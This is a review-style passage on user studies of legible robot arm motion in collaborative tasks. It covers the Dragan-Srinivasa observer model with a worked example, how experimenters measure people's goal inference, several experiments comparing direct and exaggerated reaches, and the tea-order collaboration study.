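# User Studies of Legible Robot Behavior in Collaborative Tasks

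## What legible robot motion is and how it is tested on people

A robot arm starts to reach for one of two cups that stand close together on a table. A person beside the arm holds a lid for each cup and has to get the right one ready. If the hand moves straight toward its cup, the first half of the reach looks much the same for either cup, so the person has to wait or guess. The person can decide earlier if the hand curves slightly away from the other cup.

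Researchers in human-robot interaction call a robot's reach legible when it makes the robot's intention clear to people watching. Roboticists had used the word since at least 2006, alongside "readable" and "understandable", and usually assumed that a robot moving as people expect would also make its intentions clear. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that predictability and legibility are different properties and can conflict. Most experiments since then use their vocabulary, and many also use their mathematics.

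### Functional, predictable and legible motion

Functional motion is planned to reach the goal without hitting anything, without regard to how it looks. Most robots move this way, which is enough for a robot working alone. Planners that search by random sampling often produce functional motion, so a robot's arm may twist on its way to a cup and take a different route the next time.

Predictable motion matches what an observer expects once the observer knows the goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) bases this on the principle of rational action from psychology, which says that people expect others to reach their goals efficiently. Even infants show surprise when someone does not. The efficient path for a reach across a table is normally the direct one, but observers can differ about what counts as efficient, and a robot's body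 is less familiar than a human arm.

Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion, by contrast, is what an observer expects to see when they already know the goal. For example, someone who sees a friend grinding coffee beans infers that she wants coffee, while someone who already knows she wants coffee expects her to grind beans. Dragan and Srinivasa also compare predictable motion to the habitual scrawl that anyone who knows a person would expect to find in their diary, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting people use in a note for a stranger.

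Predictability and legibility conflict only in some scenes. With a single cup on the table, or two cups far apart, a direct reach fits only one goal almost from the start, so it is both predictable and legible. When two cups are close together, the early part of a direct reach fits either one. To show which cup is the goal, the hand has to bend away from the other, and a person who already knew the goal would not expect that bend. Exaggeration does not help when the goal is the middle of three cups in a row, because a bend to either side suggests an outer cup, and the direct path is the most legible.

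Definitions of legible motion vary somewhat across the literature. Dragan and Srinivasa cite Lichtenthäler and Kirsch's 2013 definition, which requires motion both to express intent and to match expectation, so a study that follows it tests both properties together. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) notes that formulations also vary in what the robot is trying to communicate, how the observer is assumed to reason and what the observer can see. In a corridor, for instance, it may be useful for the robot to convey which side it will pass on, while its final destination may hardly matter.

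### The observer model

To move legibly, a robot needs to estimate what an observer will conclude from each part of its movement. Dragan and Srinivasa base this estimate on a cost function, C, which assigns lower numbers to paths that seem more efficient to the observer. The simplest choice for C is path length. Their examples mostly use squared velocity added up over the movement, which also favors a straight line in open space.

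The observer in the model expects the robot to take a low-cost path, but not necessarily the lowest-cost one. The probability of a path falls exponentially as its cost rises. In her thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) derives this exponential form by assuming only that the observer has some average cost in mind, then choosing the probability distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond that.

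Bayes' rule does the rest. The probability of a goal, given the path so far, is proportional to the observer's initial belief in that goal multiplied by the probability that a robot with that goal would have started out this way. A hand partway across the table could continue to the cup along endlessly many routes. Adding them all up is hard, so the model keeps only the cheapest continuation, a shortcut that Dragan and Srinivasa justify by treating the cost as quadratic. The result, slightly rearranged, is:

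P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp( V(S,G) − C(S→Q) − V(Q,G) )

S is the point where the hand started, Q is where it is now, and S→Q is the path between them. G is a candidate goal. The left-hand side is the probability that the observer gives to G after seeing the movement as far as Q. P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G before the hand moved, which is one half for each cup if there is no reason to favor either. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, V(Q,G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V(S,G) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip from S to G. Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one, and exp is the exponential function.

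The bracket measures how much of a detour the robot's movement would be if G were the goal. It is zero if the movement so far lies on the best route to G, and more negative the larger the detour. The observer guesses the goal that would make the detour smallest.

The legibility score then averages this probability over the movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(G_R | S→Q(t)) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G_R is the robot's real goal, Q(t) is the position of the hand at time t, and the weight f(t) sets how much each moment counts. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls linearly to zero at the end. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1. Early moments get more weight because almost any path reveals the goal near the end, when the person has little use for the information.

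Recent papers still use this score. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, compute it with total path length as the cost and T − t as the weight, and *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) defines legibility by the same weighted average. The assumption of a shared cost has drawn criticism. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, call it convenient but restrictive, since people rarely think of their expectations as a cost and don't need to repeat the robot's calculations in their heads. They prefer to estimate those expectations from the motions people demonstrate and the moments when people step in to correct the robot.

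### A worked example

This simplified example treats the hand as a point on a flat table and uses path length as the cost. The model multiplies each wasted centimeter by the observer's sensitivity, 0.2 per centimeter, before applying the exponential. (In the formula above, C includes this multiplier.) The hand starts at (0, 0), with the left cup at (−10, 40) and the right cup at (10, 40), in centimeters. The robot is reaching for the right cup.

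Halfway along the direct path, the hand is at (5, 20), which is 20.6 cm from the right cup and 25.0 cm from the left. Both cups were equally far from the start, and the distance already covered is the same whichever cup is the goal, so those terms cancel and only the 4.4 cm difference in remaining distance matters. Multiplying 4.4 by 0.2 gives 0.88, and 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.88)) is 0.71, so the model predicts that an observer would be 71% sure at this point that the robot is reaching for the right cup.

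If the hand instead bows outward through (10, 18), at that point it is 22.0 cm from the right cup and 29.7 cm from the left one, a difference of 7.7 cm, and the probability rises to 0.82. If the hand travels in two straight pieces, the path is 42.6 cm long, about 3% longer than the direct path of 41.2 cm. At constant speed, with the weight T − t, the legibility score over the full movement is 0.64 for the direct path and 0.70 for the bowed one. Neither score can get close to 1, because both paths start at even odds and the weight is greatest at the start.

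These numbers depend heavily on the assumed observer. If the sensitivity is doubled to 0.4, the two probabilities become 0.85 and 0.96. The numbers also depend on where the cups are. With the cups 40 cm apart, at (−20, 40) and (20, 40), the original observer would already be 94% sure halfway along the direct path, so bending the path would increase that certainty only a little.

The example also shows a weakness in the model. The distance already covered cancels out, so the model does not penalize a strange path. If the hand moves to (60, 18), half a meter to the right of the right cup, the model still gives a 98% probability that the robot is reaching for that cup. A real person might well think that the arm had broken or was reaching for something else. Dragan and Srinivasa proved a stronger result for their squared-velocity cost. With two goals, a planner that keeps improving the legibility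 score can push the path outward without limit. They therefore cap the cost of the path and trust the model only below the cap. Because the amount of exaggeration can vary, two studies of "legible" motion may have shown people quite different paths.

### What experimenters measure

The score is only a prediction of what people will guess, and experimenters check it against actual guesses in two main ways. In the first, participants watch a video and stop it as soon as they feel sure of the robot's goal. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) combined the stopping time and the answer into one number, which was zero for a wrong guess and higher the earlier a right guess came. They slowed the videos to 28 seconds so that differences in reaction time would matter little. In the second, the experimenter stops the movement at a fixed point and asks everyone to guess the goal,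 and often to rate their confidence, for example from 1 to 7. This measures how accurately people guess after seeing part of a movement. Readers should compare that accuracy with chance, which is 50% with two possible goals and 25% with four.

The methods can give different results for the same motion. Stopping times depend on both what viewers can see and how cautious they are. If some viewers answer immediately and the others wait until the end, the times also provide almost no information about the middle of the path. With a fixed cut-off, every viewer answers, but only at one point in the motion.

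Testing predictability requires a different procedure because participants have to know the goal beforehand. In Dragan and Srinivasa's version, people imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched the robot's actual path and rated how well it matched.

When a person shares a task with the robot, timing is more informative than the person's guess about the robot's goal. Coordination time runs from the start of the robot's movement until the person shows, by word or action, that they have correctly inferred the goal. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), participants filled tea orders with a robot arm, and coordination time ended when they named the goal aloud or reached for the right ingredients, whichever came first. Total task time continues until the last item is in place. It is closer to what an employer would care about,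 but it also includes the person's own work, and time saved in inferring the goal is easily lost if the person looks at the robot again.

Fluency is harder to pin down. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, describes it as the coordinated meshing of the activities of a well-synchronized team, and separates objective measures from subjective ones. The objective measures come from a stopwatch:

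- human idle time and robot idle time, the share of the task each partner spends doing nothing;
- concurrent activity, the share in which both are active;
- functional delay, the gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's, which turns negative when the second partner starts early.

The subjective measures come from a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with a set of statements. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) lists eight of Hoffman's statements, including that the team worked fluently together, that the robot was trustworthy and that the robot was uncooperative, which is scored in reverse. Researchers usually average several statements into a scale and report how consistently people answer them as Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the answers rise and fall together. A high alpha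 does not show that the scale measures the quality it is named for.

The difference between a construct and its measure matters most for trust. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, distinguish a construct, such as trust in a robot, from the questionnaire used to measure it. They doubt that asking people whether they trust a robot they have only seen on video captures their actual trust, and they add that participants may answer kindly to please the experimenter. Behavior, such as how close people stand to the robot or how soon they step in to correct its arm, is a different kind of evidence. Pagliarani and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is a state of the person, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot. A motion that increased trust without making the robot more trustworthy would not be an improvement.

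Studies usually measure workload, meaning how taxing people find a task, with the Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and a weighted average of the six ratings gives the overall score. The performance rating is the person's own opinion, so *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), a study in which people help robots recover from failures, separately records task success from the state of the task.

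### Study designs and the choice of comparison

In a within-subjects study, every participant experiences every kind of motion. Comparing each person's results across the motions removes much of the noise that comes from some people being quicker than others, and participants can say which motion they preferred. The drawback is carry-over. People get better with practice, and they may work out the order in which the robot picks things up or guess what the experimenter hopes to see. The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which spreads the possible orders of the motions evenly over the participants; three motions can come in six orders. A practice round reduces the novelty but also teaches people what to expect. Dragan and colleagues had the robot move predictably in their practice round, which set that motion as the norm. They also told participants that they would be comparing three "programs",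 so that nobody would look for differences in the movement.

In a between-subjects study, each participant sees only one kind of motion. This prevents carryover between conditions, but differences between people add noise to the comparison, so the study needs more participants. It is often the only sensible design when participants must guess the robot's goal, because having seen the robot take the right-hand cup once will probably bias a viewer's guess about the second video. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore showed the legible and predictable paths to separate groups when the task was to guess the goal, and showed both paths to the same people when the task was to rate how well each matched their expectation.

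Where the study takes place matters as much. A person watching a video only has to guess the robot's goal. A person working beside a robot arm also has a job that competes for their attention, and the arm could hit them. Someone who meets a robot in a public place may not be thinking about it at all.

Hoffman and Zhao advise researchers to check that a hypothesis contains the words "compared to", and to choose a fair baseline for the new method. For legible motion, the baseline practically determines what the study tests. Comparing it with functional motion tests whether it helps to consider the observer at all, while comparing it with predictable motion tests whether exaggeration adds anything to a plain, efficient reach. The second test is harder because the two paths may differ by a few centimeters.

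Functional motion also varies, because a random planner yields a different path on each run. Dragan and colleagues generated a small set of paths and kept the one with the lowest legibility score, to bring out cases where functional motion happens to mislead. This is a reasonable way to find out how much harm careless motion can do, but the resulting gap will be wider than the gap from an average functional path. They also gave every motion the same duration. This makes coordination times comparable, but it hides the extra time a longer path would otherwise take, because the hand moves faster to cover it.

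*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a hallway study, makes three comparisons in one design. The first compares legible navigation with a baseline without legibility to test whether legibility helps. The second compares a robot that makes its destination legible with robots that make their passing side legible, to test what a pedestrian needs to know. The third compares a robot that holds to one side with robots that adapt to the pedestrian's reaction, to test whether the signaled side should stay fixed.

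Even when the legible path is compared with a fair alternative, other cues can reveal the goal. In their videos of a robot arm, Dragan and Srinivasa kept the timing, elbow position and hand opening the same for both paths. In videos of a human reaching, they cropped out the head so that viewers couldn't follow the eyes. The layout of the scene also affects the comparison. In the worked example, the direct path scores 0.71 when the cups are 20 cm apart, which leaves plenty of room for a bend to help. When they are 40 cm apart, a bend could add at most 0.06 at the halfway point.

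## Experiments in which people watch a robot and guess its goal

In the simplest experiments on legible motion, people watch a robot arm reach toward one of several objects, usually on video and occasionally in person. They name the goal when they feel sure of it or when the experimenter stops the movement. An online session can take only a few minutes, so video studies often have a hundred or more participants, while studies with a real robot have 30 or 40.

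### Direct and exaggerated reaches compared

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa published in 2013 and that Dragan also describes in her thesis. They recruited 432 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and divided them between a guessing task and a task about expectations. In the guessing task, each person watched one video of a character reaching for the right-hand one of two objects that stood close together, and stopped the video when they recognized the goal. The character was a dot, a two-armed mobile robot named HERB or a human actor, and its reach was either direct or exaggerated to the right. The researchers designed these paths by hand. HERB's exaggerated reach scored 0.67 on the legibility formula and its direct reach 0.63, so the model predicted only a small gain.

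People recognized the goal sooner from the exaggerated reach. The average score, which combines speed and accuracy, was 6.75 for exaggerated reaches and 5.73 for direct ones. Someone guessing at random moments without looking would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two kinds of reach is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but judging by the published test statistic, the choice of path accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

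Scoring every wrong guess as zero is harsh, because a viewer who guesses wrong early would normally see the mistake before the hand arrives. Dragan therefore also estimated the chance of a correct guess at each moment, assuming that every viewer starts at 50% and ends at 100%. By this estimate, viewers of the exaggerated reach were more likely to be right throughout. The advantage looked smaller for the human actor, whose viewers were usually right but took longer to answer, though the differences between characters were not significant. Dragan suspects that people know human reaching so well that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate.

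In the expectation task, people drew a straight line for the dot, as the model assumes. For HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew bent ones, and people rated the exaggerated reach as at least as close to what they expected as the direct one. Dragan then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was too big to go straight without knocking over the other object. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object to help grasp the bottle.

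These answers are also a problem for the guessing task, because the observer model depends on which path viewers consider efficient, and the viewers did not agree on one. Seeing the robot move seems to help. When 16 other participants first watched HERB make a direct reach in a different scene, 70% picked the direct reach as the one they expected.

### How far exaggeration can go

Later in 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa used a planner to compute the paths and varied the cap on a path's cost, which limits how far it can depart from the direct path. The cap they label 0 is set at the lowest possible cost and allows only the direct path. The other six caps double from 10 to 320. Each participant watched a dot follow one of the seven paths toward one of two goals. Of the 320 people recruited, 297 gave usable answers.

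The scores rose with the cap until it reached 40, and every path with a cap of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the direct one. The choice of path accounts for about a fifth of the variation in scores here, compared with 2% in the earlier experiment. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since this study used only the dot and had seven paths instead of two. But they suggest that exaggerating a path can improve scores more than a small, hand-drawn bend does.

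The scores leveled off when the exaggeration became extreme, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected them to fall again. With a cap of 320, however, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end. To find out how viewers interpreted the middle of the path, the researchers showed 90 people the first half in a follow-up study and asked them to guess the goal and rate their confidence.

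Confidence was highest with the cap of 40, above both the direct path and the most exaggerated one. The paper reports p = 0.45 for the comparison with the most exaggerated path, but this is probably a misprint, because the test statistic printed beside it, t(57) = 2.43, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. People who saw the most exaggerated path were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal (t = 5.7, p < 0.001).

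The observer model cannot represent that belief, because it divides all of the probability among the listed goals. The best cap, 40, is an amount of squared velocity in one particular scene, so a designer with a different table or a faster arm would have to test people again to find the limit.

### What the observer can see

The legibility formula uses the hand's real position in space, but a viewer sees the hand from only one angle. A bend to the right in the hand's path is obvious to someone sitting across the table from the robot, but someone sitting beside the robot may hardly notice it because the hand is moving toward or away from them.

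*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) dealt with this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image the viewer sees and applying the formula there. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher in the image, so the planner bends the path upward instead of sideways. The researchers compared these paths with paths planned without regard to the viewer. Both kinds had the same duration and path cost, so neither could exaggerate more than the other. The researchers stopped each 22-second video after 6, 12 and 18 seconds and asked participants to guess the goal and rate their confidence.

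When 196 people watched a dot from the side, the paths planned for that view scored higher, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.04). Scores for both paths dropped at the last stop, when the dot came down toward its goal. Several viewers wrote that the dot seemed to be changing goals. They had learned that "up" meant "far", so they took "down" to mean "near".

Nikolaidis and colleagues then used a simulated arm with seven joints, which 189 people saw from the side and 89 from a three-quarter view. Correct guesses averaged 20% for the ordinary "legible" paths, which were planned without regard to the viewer, and 44% for the paths planned for the view. If the scene held two bottles, as in the paper's other examples, people could have scored 50% by guessing at random. The ordinary paths would then have misled people from these angles, and planning for the view would have removed most of that harm.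 Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that from some viewpoints no movement of the arm may be enough, and suggest that the robot should also use its head and torso.

Objects can also hide part of the movement. In another of their experiments, 94 people watched a dot pass behind a screen with a small window in it. One path went past the window. The other, planned as if the viewer could see everything, bent to the right and missed it. The path past the window scored higher (p = 0.01), and nearly all of the difference came at the middle stop, when only one group had glimpsed the dot through the window. By the last stop the dot was in the open again, and the two groups did about equally well. A robot can therefore exaggerate only the parts of a reach that people can see.

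### Straight reaches that do as well

Several researchers have found that exaggeration does not help, or even does harm. For *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths* (2014), Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people in front of Baxter, a two-armed robot built to work close to people. Fifteen colored cups stood in a row between them and the robot, and ten were targets. Participants turned a pointer toward the cup they thought the robot was reaching for, which recorded their guesses continuously. Each person watched 150 eight-second reaches.

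People settled on the right cup soonest when the hand traveled in a straight line and pointed at the cup all the way. They were second fastest when the hand pointed at the cup but followed a curved path. Of the five kinds of path, they were slowest with the one the researchers call "shortest", which minimizes how much the joints turn rather than how far the hand travels. On that path the hand often overshot the cup and had to come back.

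Zhao and colleagues present the success of the straight path as a departure from the 2013 results, but their data don't show that it did better than the curved one. They list every pair of motions that differed significantly, in three blocks of trials and by three measures, and the straight and curved pointing paths are never among them. The angle of the hand had a clearer effect. When the hand followed the same straight line but pointed down at the table, people took significantly longer to settle on the right cup. The 2013 comparison could hardly have shown such an effect, because the researchers fixed how HERB's wrist rotated and varied the path.

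The long row of cups probably explains why the curve did not help, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. The outermost targets were cups 3 and 13 of 15, so every target seems to have had neighbors on both sides. For such a target, the observer model also favors the direct path.

*Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) reports a result that is harder to explain away, because the scene had only two objects. The researchers first studied how people make their own reaches clear. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles while the experimenter worked on a laptop, and again while he watched and they tried to show him, by movement alone, which bottle they wanted. When trying to communicate, they took 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650, and opened their hand to its widest after 59% of the reach instead of 71%. Many also changed their grip,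 for instance by taking the farther bottle from above. Hardly anyone exaggerated the path of the reach.

Kebüde and colleagues then gave a simulated arm every combination of these four cues: a slower reach, an early opening of the hand, a different grip and an exaggerated path. Thirty people watched 96 videos and stopped each one when they felt sure of the target. The score is the fraction of the video that had played when they stopped it, or 1 if the guess was wrong, so lower is better.

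| Cues in the reach | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.629 |
| Slower reach | 0.504 |
| Different grip | 0.515 |
| Exaggerated path and different grip | 0.493 |
| Slower reach and different grip | 0.460 |
| All four cues | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone worsened the guesses about as much as all four cues together improved them. The scoring is slightly biased toward slower reaches, because the time a viewer needs to press a key is a smaller fraction of a longer video, but this can't explain why exaggeration made the guesses worse.

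Kebüde and colleagues blame the single camera position, the poor sense of depth on a screen and their choice to exaggerate the robot's motion only sideways. This explanation is plausible for two of their three layouts, in which one object stood directly or diagonally in front of the other. It is less convincing for the third, in which the objects stood side by side, because the camera faced the robot from across the table, so a sideways bend should be easy to see.

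Other differences from the 2013 studies may matter more. Kebüde and colleagues modeled their paths on one participant's movements, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's planner maximized the legibility score, so the bend may have come at the wrong time or been the wrong size. The sample frames also cover about two seconds, compared with 28 in the study of exaggeration, so viewers may have had little time to work out what an odd movement meant. Participants had also watched six plain reaches first, which may have made the bent ones look like errors. The harm disappeared when the grip changed as well, perhaps because the bend then looked like preparation for a different grasp.

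The robot's appearance may also matter. *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared several designs for arm movements. According to Kebüde and colleagues, it found that simple and straight motions can be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how human-like the robot is. That would fit the disagreement about HERB, because a bend is informative only to someone who expected a straight line, and people may not expect one from every robot.

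### Ten methods scored on the same reaches

By 2022 there were many competing formulas for legibility, and researchers had usually tested each one by comparing its best path with a rival's on one or two reaches. Comparing every pair of ten formulas this way would take 45 experiments. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, instead designed a set of reaches by hand, measured how often people guessed the goal of each, and checked how closely each formula's scores followed those results. Researchers can then test another formula against the same guesses without recruiting new participants.

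In the main test by Wallkotter and colleagues, 640 people watched videos of a real arm reaching for one of three objects. Each person saw one of eight reaches, stopped at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way. The correlation between the legibility formulas' scores and people's accuracy was mostly around 0.5, where 1 would mean the formula ranked the clips exactly as people did. One method did much better, but it uses people's actual guesses, so it takes as much work as running the experiment. Wallkotter and colleagues recommend a formula from Bodden's group that scores the hand's direction of movement relative to the goal.

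Even the 0.5 correlation may overstate how well a formula measures legibility. People guess better when they have seen more of a reach, and many of the formulas also give higher scores when the hand is closer to its goal. A formula could therefore correlate fairly well with people's guesses just by tracking how far the reach had progressed, even if it couldn't distinguish a clear path from a confusing one. The same effect hurt the methods that subtract points for path length. Their correlations were negative because the clips that showed more of the movement also contained longer paths.

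A smaller test had 102 people watch two simulated reaches, each stopped halfway, from one of three angles. Dragan's formula correlated negatively with people's guesses. It ranked the straight reach as more legible, but people found the other one clearer. Zhao's and Kebüde's results would suggest the opposite error. With only two reaches, a formula that ignores the camera angle makes just one comparison, so this is weak evidence against it. The angle did affect how well people guessed. Apart from the method that uses people's guesses, only Nikolaidis's formula takes the angle into account, but it builds on Dragan's and so ranked the reaches in the same wrong order.

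### Cluttered tables

Because Bodden's method had ranked highly, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) treated a planner from the same group as the state of the art and tested it on a crowded table in *Through the Clutter*. Forty people watched Baxter robots in person, with either five objects in a row or 20 objects in an irregular arrangement. The robot paused twice during each reach, and each time participants ranked the five objects they thought it was most likely reaching for.

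Bodden's planner keeps the hand high until it is over the target and then lowers it. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues compared this with their own planner, in which the target attracts the hand like a magnet and the other objects repel it. The repelling force depends on how unevenly the objects are spread over the table and how close each one is to the straight route. The hand therefore steers around the other objects, and an extra step smooths the path so that the hand only descends.

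With five objects, the two planners did about equally well. With 20, people's first choices were much farther from the real target for both planners (p < 0.0001), but the new planner did better than Bodden's. The difference was clear at the first pause (p < 0.0001) and less clear at the second (p < 0.05).

It is less certain how much of the harm came from clutter itself. A random first choice is right one time in five with five objects and one time in 20 with 20, so people would have done worse on the crowded table even if the objects had been neatly spaced. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues also did not include a direct reach, so their study can't show whether either planner improved on one. Many participants thought a straight line would be easier to follow. They also complained about sharp turns and sudden stops, although the stops were part of the experiment and a working robot would not make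 them.

### From watching to working together

A correct guess shows that the movement contained enough information, at that moment, for someone looking for it. Collaboration requires at least this much. If people who are only watching can't tell which bottle the arm is reaching for, a busy colleague standing in the same place probably can't either.

Success at guessing is weaker evidence that people will work better with the robot. Participants know they have to guess and usually know which objects are possible answers, and a wrong guess has almost no consequences for them. In the slowed videos, they also have far more time than a real reach would allow. In Kebüde's experiment, the gap between the plain reach and the best combination of cues was 9% of a video lasting about two seconds, or less than a fifth of a second, which would not help a co-worker who was looking down at the time.

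These experiments may also understate the value of legible motion. Zhao and colleagues first collected guesses through a web page, which took more attention than the pointer did, and the gap between the best and worst motions was wider with the web page. They suggest that a co-worker with other things to think about might benefit more from a clear movement than their participants did. People in the same room as a robot can also lean over for a better view, which they can't do with a video.

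Most of these experiments also leave out functional motion, which is likely to cause the most trouble at work. They compare an exaggerated reach with a direct one, or one legible planner with another. Dragan and colleagues included functional motion in a 2015 study in which people shared a task with a robot, and found that changing from functional to predictable motion made more difference than changing from predictable to legible motion.

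## Laboratory experiments in which people share a task with a robot arm

The evidence that legible motion helps people work with a robot arm, and not only guess its goal, comes largely from one 2015 experiment. Dragan and colleagues asked 18 people to fill tea orders with HERB, the robot from the 2013 videos. Later studies, which added more people to the task or had the robot also infer the person's intentions, found more mixed results.

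### The tea-order experiment

For each order, HERB fetched one of four colored cups while the participant collected ingredients from the bin of the same color, so the participant couldn't start until they knew which cup HERB was reaching for. Both put their items on a tray and moved on to the next order.

Each round consisted of four orders. Participants knew that HERB would take the two front cups first and then the two back cups, so they had to infer its goal only in the first and third orders; in the second and fourth, only one cup was left in the row. The front cups were far apart, so a direct reach showed early which one HERB would take. The back cups were closer together and farther from the robot, which made the goal of a direct reach harder to infer. The main results therefore come from the third order alone.

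Each participant did a practice round and then three test rounds, one each with functional, predictable and legible motion. HERB did not react to the person's actions and took the cups in the same sequence in all three test rounds, so every participant saw identical movements. One participant noticed the sequence and identified the third cup almost immediately in the last round, which for that person used functional motion.

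On the third order, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker with it. People took longest with functional motion (p < 0.0001 compared with predictable motion). On the first order, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the observer model predicts for cups that are far apart.

When the arm moved functionally, people worked while it was moving, although Dragan and colleagues had expected them to wait for it to stop. Some leaned back or carried their ingredients to the tray in a curve, as if to avoid the arm. Their main complaint was that the robot was hard to coordinate with, not that they felt unsafe. One participant called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up. Some people hesitated even on the second and fourth orders, when they already knew the cup.

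### From faster inference to faster work

Participants finished their part of the order sooner with predictable motion than with functional motion (p < 0.0001). Total task time did not differ significantly between predictable and legible motion (p = 0.27), although 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion, which chance would not easily explain. Legible motion probably saved a little time, but much less than 33% of the total task time.

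Participants lost part of the time they had gained from the legible motion because they then took slightly longer to gather the ingredients. The video recordings show that this happened because some participants who had inferred the right cup early hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. The way the researchers measured coordination time may also have contributed to the gap, because the clock stopped as soon as a participant named the right cup aloud. People may name a color before they are sure enough to act on it, since a wrong guess has no consequences.

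The task also limited how much faster inference could shorten an order. An order was complete only when both the cup and the ingredients were on the tray, and HERB took longer than the participants did. If, for example, HERB needed 12 seconds to deliver the cup and the person needed 6 seconds to gather the ingredients, the order would take 12 seconds whether the person inferred the goal after 3 seconds or after 2. If gathering took 10 seconds instead, inferring the goal one second earlier would shorten the order from 13 seconds to 12.

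Timing in this experiment stopped when the last ingredient touched the tray, so total task time measured only the person's part. Even a clear improvement would not have meant more tea served per hour. Legible motion should save the most time in jobs where the person's work is long and can't start until they know the robot's goal.

### What people preferred and what they expected

At the end of the session, participants chose the program they had been fastest with, the one they found easiest and the one they preferred. Together, these choices favored legible over predictable motion (p < 0.01), and 12 of the 18 participants preferred legible motion overall.

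Participants rated functional motion lowest on every scale, including fluency, trust and safety. They tended to rate legible motion slightly higher than predictable motion, with the largest gap in fluency, but none of these differences was significant, and they felt equally safe with both. There may have been little room for improvement, since participants rated how easy it was to predict the cup at an average of 6 out of 7 for predictable motion and 6.61 for legible motion. A forced choice can reveal a small preference even when ratings are nearly equal.

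One participant preferred the functional motion, and a couple rated it the most intelligent of the three motions, possibly because its random turns looked deliberate. People described the robot as searching before it chose a cup, or as having tricked them.

Participants tended to say that the legible motion was closer to what they expected, although Dragan and colleagues had predicted they would say this of the direct reach. Some called the legible motion "direct" or "efficient", although it was neither, and some wrongly remembered the direct reach as heading for the other cup at first. The researchers call this rationalization, meaning that people who found a movement easy to work with came to believe they would have expected it.

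The reported correlation of 0.91 between people's ratings of predictability and legibility is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation includes functional motion, which people rated low on both scales. One such motion can produce a high correlation by itself. The participants' mistaken descriptions of the direct reach are better evidence.

The researchers then tested whether people would still rationalize if they didn't need to infer the robot's goal. In the online follow-up mentioned earlier, 16 people only had to imagine HERB's reach and pick the video that came closer to it. They chose the direct reach about 70% of the time (p = 0.025, which fits 32 choices, so each person probably made two).

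This supports the explanation, but the two groups differed in more than the need to coordinate. The online participants formed their expectations before they saw the reaches, while the people who worked with HERB described theirs afterward, so hindsight could account for part of the difference. Either way, people who have already worked with a robot are poor judges of whether it moved as they would have expected.

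### Equal durations and a worst-case functional path

Dragan and colleagues gave all the movements the same duration, so their results leave out the extra time that a longer path would normally take. A slight bend adds little time, since the bowed path in the earlier worked example was only 3% longer than the direct one. But HERB was the slower partner, so any delay in its reach would have delayed the whole order.

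Giving the motions equal durations probably also made functional motion look worse. A twisting path is usually longer than a direct one, so the hand had to move faster along it, and people had less time to make sense of each turn.

The researchers also used the least legible of several functional paths, which widened the gap between functional and predictable motion. That choice does not affect the comparison between predictable and legible motion, but this comparison is limited because all 18 participants saw the same direct reach and the same legible one, toward the same cup, in the test order. Recruiting more people would give a better estimate of the benefit in that scene, but finding out whether 33% is typical would require testing more scenes.

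In her thesis, Dragan (2015) adds that the task was more contrived than she had hoped and that four orders was a short time to work together. She expects people to need legible motion less as they work with a robot for longer and get used to how it moves. But some scenes would remain ambiguous. People still exaggerate their movements when they work together, even though they know very well how human arms move.

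### One robot serving three people

When several people depend on the same robot, a movement that curves away from one person may curve toward another. Faria, Silva and colleagues (2017) examined this in *Me and You Together*, using a Baxter robot that poured water into cups held by 33 participants in 11 groups of three. The robot picked the next cup at random, and each person had to work out whether it was theirs. Those who thought it was helped the robot by going along with its movement, and the others moved their cups slightly away.

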